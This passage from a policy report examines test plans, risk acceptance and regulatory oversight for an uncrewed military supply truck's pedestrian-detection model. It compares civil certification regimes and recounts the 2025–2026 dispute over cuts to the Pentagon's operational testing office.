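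However, the comparison leaves out who bears the risk. The convoy drivers took a dangerous job, while the depot workers only walk across a yard. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) points out that a risk people accept in practice is not always ethically acceptable, and that residual risk also falls on affected communities. The best choice is probably to release the truck with an automatic ban on driving in fog, run the fog tests over the next two winters, and lift the ban if the truck passes. If fog were common and no sensor could recognise it, refusing to release the truck would be more sensible.

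### What to settle before the results arrive

A government that has spent three years on a truck will be tempted to find reasons to accept it. Suppose the model misses 2 people in the 299 encounters. The true miss rate could be as high as 2.1 percent, and a plan that allowed two misses would have needed 628 encounters. The contractor can still argue that the observed rate, 0.67 percent, is below the limit of 1 percent. If both parties signed the plan beforehand, they have already agreed that this result is a failure.

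They also need to decide how to combine the pass marks. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes requiring high-risk systems to meet every threshold and using weighted averages only for low-risk uses. If the truck scored 60 out of 100 for detecting people and 95 for both avoiding needless stops and delivering on time, its average of 83 would clear an overall pass mark of 80. Separate pass marks prevent this, but good systems can also fail them. A truck with a 95 percent chance of passing each of ten independent tests has only a 60 percent chance of passing them all. The government should therefore set separate marks only where a failure would change its decision.

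**Who may accept the risk.** Under the US military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, and the acquisition rules that go with it, a programme manager can accept low and medium risks, but more senior officials must decide on more serious ones. A user representative must also agree to accepting the most serious risks. The truck's user representative would probably come from the transport unit, so the government should also consult the people who work in the yard. The plan should name the official who will sign, because otherwise the truck could enter service with each office assuming that another had accepted the risk.

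**What forces new tests.** *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) divides acceptance criteria for automated vehicles into global ones, which cover overall performance, and ones for particular scenarios. The developer has to define both, show that the vehicle meets them, and use field data to show that it continues to do so. With 50 trucks driving 100,000 hours a year, the government could order new tests after any of these:

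- The contractor retrains the model or changes the lens, the computer, or the tracking or braking software.
- The government wants to use the truck at a new kind of depot or in weather outside its domain.
- The truck hits somebody. At the permitted rate, the fleet would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one collision in a year, so one doesn't prove that the truck is over its limit, but it is reason enough to stop and investigate.
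- The radar stops the trucks for 16 or more people in a year whom the camera missed. A model exactly at the 1 percent limit would miss about 10 of the year's 1,000 people, and would miss 16 or more only about one year in twenty.
- The trucks meet far more people than expected. At 1,500 encounters a year instead of 1,000, the expected number of collisions rises by half, even though the model hasn't changed.

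The contract should also say what happens to the trucks during the new tests. They might stop completely after a collision, but keep running at a lower speed while engineers study why the cameras are missing more objects. For planned retraining, the government could use predetermined change control plans like the FDA's.

### Who decides in civil industries

In aviation, medicine and road transport, manufacturers run most of the tests. The three fields differ mainly in whom manufacturers have to convince before the first sale.

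| Product | Who decides in the United States | Who decides in the European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which lets authorised company staff make many of the findings | EASA, which lets approved design companies take some smaller decisions |
| Medical devices | The FDA, except for most low-risk devices | A notified body, except for most devices in the lowest class |
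| Road vehicles | The manufacturer | A national approval authority |

In the United States, carmakers have certified since 1966 that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards. One standard, adopted in 2024, specifies track tests in which a car has to brake for pedestrian dummies by day and by night. The federal road safety agency doesn't approve cars before they go on sale, but it can test them afterwards, investigate defects and order recalls. Some states, including California, also require permits for driverless cars.

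A driverless car company is therefore responsible for much of the decision to deploy. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes how the company reviews whether its cars are ready and, after approving them, monitors whether they still meet the metrics it used. Waymo's later crash record suggests that a careful company can make this decision well. Uber's crash in Tempe shows the weakness of relying on the company, because no outsider had to examine the car's one-second braking delay before it drove on public roads.

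In the European Union, a national authority must approve each type of vehicle before deployment. The authority designates an organisation, called a technical service, to run or witness tests. EU rules for fully driverless vehicles, adopted in 2022, also require the authority to assess the manufacturer's safety analysis and safety management. The rules give an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. The supply truck's limit of one collision per million hours would be equally strict if one in ten of its collisions were fatal.

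Both the United States and Europe require aircraft makers to get approval before an aircraft enters service. The makers do most of the testing, and the authorities review the results and take part in some of the flights. The Boeing 737 MAX had this approval before its two fatal crashes, so prior approval protects people only if the authority understands what it is approving. The general airworthiness rules are binding, but EASA's data objectives for learned models are still guidance.

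The American government is more directly involved in reviewing medical devices than European governments are. The FDA reviews high-risk devices and many moderate-risk ones. The maker of a moderate-risk device usually has to show that the device is as safe and effective as a similar one already on the market, so a new model that reads X-rays may need only to match an older one. In Europe, a notified body, which is an organisation that a national government designates and the maker pays, examines the maker's evidence and quality system. This adds an outside check, but the notified body has a commercial reason to be accommodating because the maker can take later products elsewhere.

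Article 9(5) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to ensure that the risk remaining from each hazard, and the overall remaining risk, is judged acceptable, according to *Acceptable Misalignment*. The article doesn't set a numerical limit for acceptable risk. The Act as adopted gave providers of AI in products such as medical devices until August 2027 to comply. It leaves aircraft and road vehicles mainly to sector-specific laws and exempts systems built solely for military use.

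American vehicle standards also exempt vehicles built to military specifications and sold directly to the armed forces. In either place, the truck's buyer would have to do much of the regulator's job itself.

### The dispute over American military testing

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, to cut its civilian staff to 30 posts. The office had 126 authorised posts, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*. The order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), also ended the office's contractor support within a week. Hegseth's stated reasons were that an internal review had found redundant functions that the law didn't require, that these slowed the delivery of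 weapons, and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year.

Former Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall said that the scope of the Pentagon's test office had grown over the years and that scaling it back might make sense, though he also valued its work and called it an "honest broker". William LaPlante, a former head of Pentagon acquisition, opposed the cuts because programme managers and manufacturers may not tell the department whether they tested properly. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* reports both views.

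The testing office has since also argued for faster methods. In DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the acting director supports greatly reducing the separation between contractor, developmental and operational testing, and using data from all three. He also wants diagnostics built into software and says the office has kept its independence. These methods would suit the truck, but somebody independent still has to analyse the data, and that takes staff.

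Auditors had also criticised the old way of working. A letter from critics in Congress (Office of Senator Warren, 2026) says the Government Accountability Office found in December 2025 that most of the department's weapons spending went through programmes whose policies largely failed to reflect practices such as involving testers early. The auditors and the department therefore agree that testing needs to change, but disagree about the effect of the cuts.

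GAO's June 2026 audit, *Weapon Systems Testing*, concluded that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests. Staff told the auditors that they had more programmes to cover, sometimes in fields they didn't know, and that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls. Ending a support contract had also disrupted access to test data for about two months.

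Scanlon notes that the audit found a risk but no confirmed case of a faulty weapon reaching troops. According to GAO, the office was back to 45 authorised civilian posts by January 2026. The number of programmes it oversaw fell from 265 to 173 in a year, but some had finished testing, merged or been cancelled, so the staff cuts don't explain the whole fall. The office oversaw only 15 of about 110 programmes on one fast acquisition route, and staff feared that the armed services might use that route to avoid operational tests. If the truck's programme used it, the government could not assume that DOT&E would check the test plan.

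The Department of War's January 2026 *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to fast fielding and creates the Barrier Removal Board, which can waive non-statutory requirements. The department's reason is that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Hegseth made a similar argument in November 2025, when he said the department meant to accept more acquisition risk to reduce operational risk. That operational risk includes, for example, the danger to a soldier who has to drive in a convoy because the uncrewed truck is still being tested.

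The strategy's 30-day limit for deploying newly released commercial models is a delivery target and a criterion for choosing suppliers, and it doesn't require anyone to skip tests. It concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, so it wouldn't cover the truck's camera model. If the truck had the same deadline, a crew staging 30 encounters a day could finish 299 in ten working days, but it couldn't produce enough fog for the testing.

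In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) call the removal of old barriers overdue but insufficient. They argue that hurried evaluation can defeat the purpose of fast adoption, because soldiers learn to distrust a model whose failures nobody has studied, and then stop using it. They report that the department missed its July deadline for demonstrating its main AI projects, but they give no cause for the delay, so it doesn't show that faster testing failed.

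GAO's October 2026 audit, *Artificial Intelligence*, examined how the department carries out its policy on responsible AI, which is meant to speed up adoption by building justified trust. It recommends that the AI office define how its coordinating council works and address the office's staff shortage. The council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and 29 of the 64 planned tasks were incomplete in April 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog report on the audit. The department agreed with both recommendations. The Air Force also told the auditors that it could learn too little about the data and algorithms behind suppliers' proprietary models. The truck's testers would have the same problem without good contract terms.

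Outsiders now have less information to judge the dispute with. In the summer of 2026, the testing office removed its annual reports from public view. An official said adversaries could use AI to compile profiles of American weaknesses from the reports, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). Critics answer that the law requires an unclassified version and that Congress uses the reports to decide what to fund. POGO, a watchdog group, has republished them.

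Congress has also required the department to request enough money for the testing office to do its legal duties. The board can't waive that law or the statute on operational testing of major weapon programmes. Since that statute may not cover the truck, the government should protect the truck's tests by writing them into the contract. A waiver from the board then wouldn't release the contractor from the 299 encounters unless the government also agreed to change the contract.
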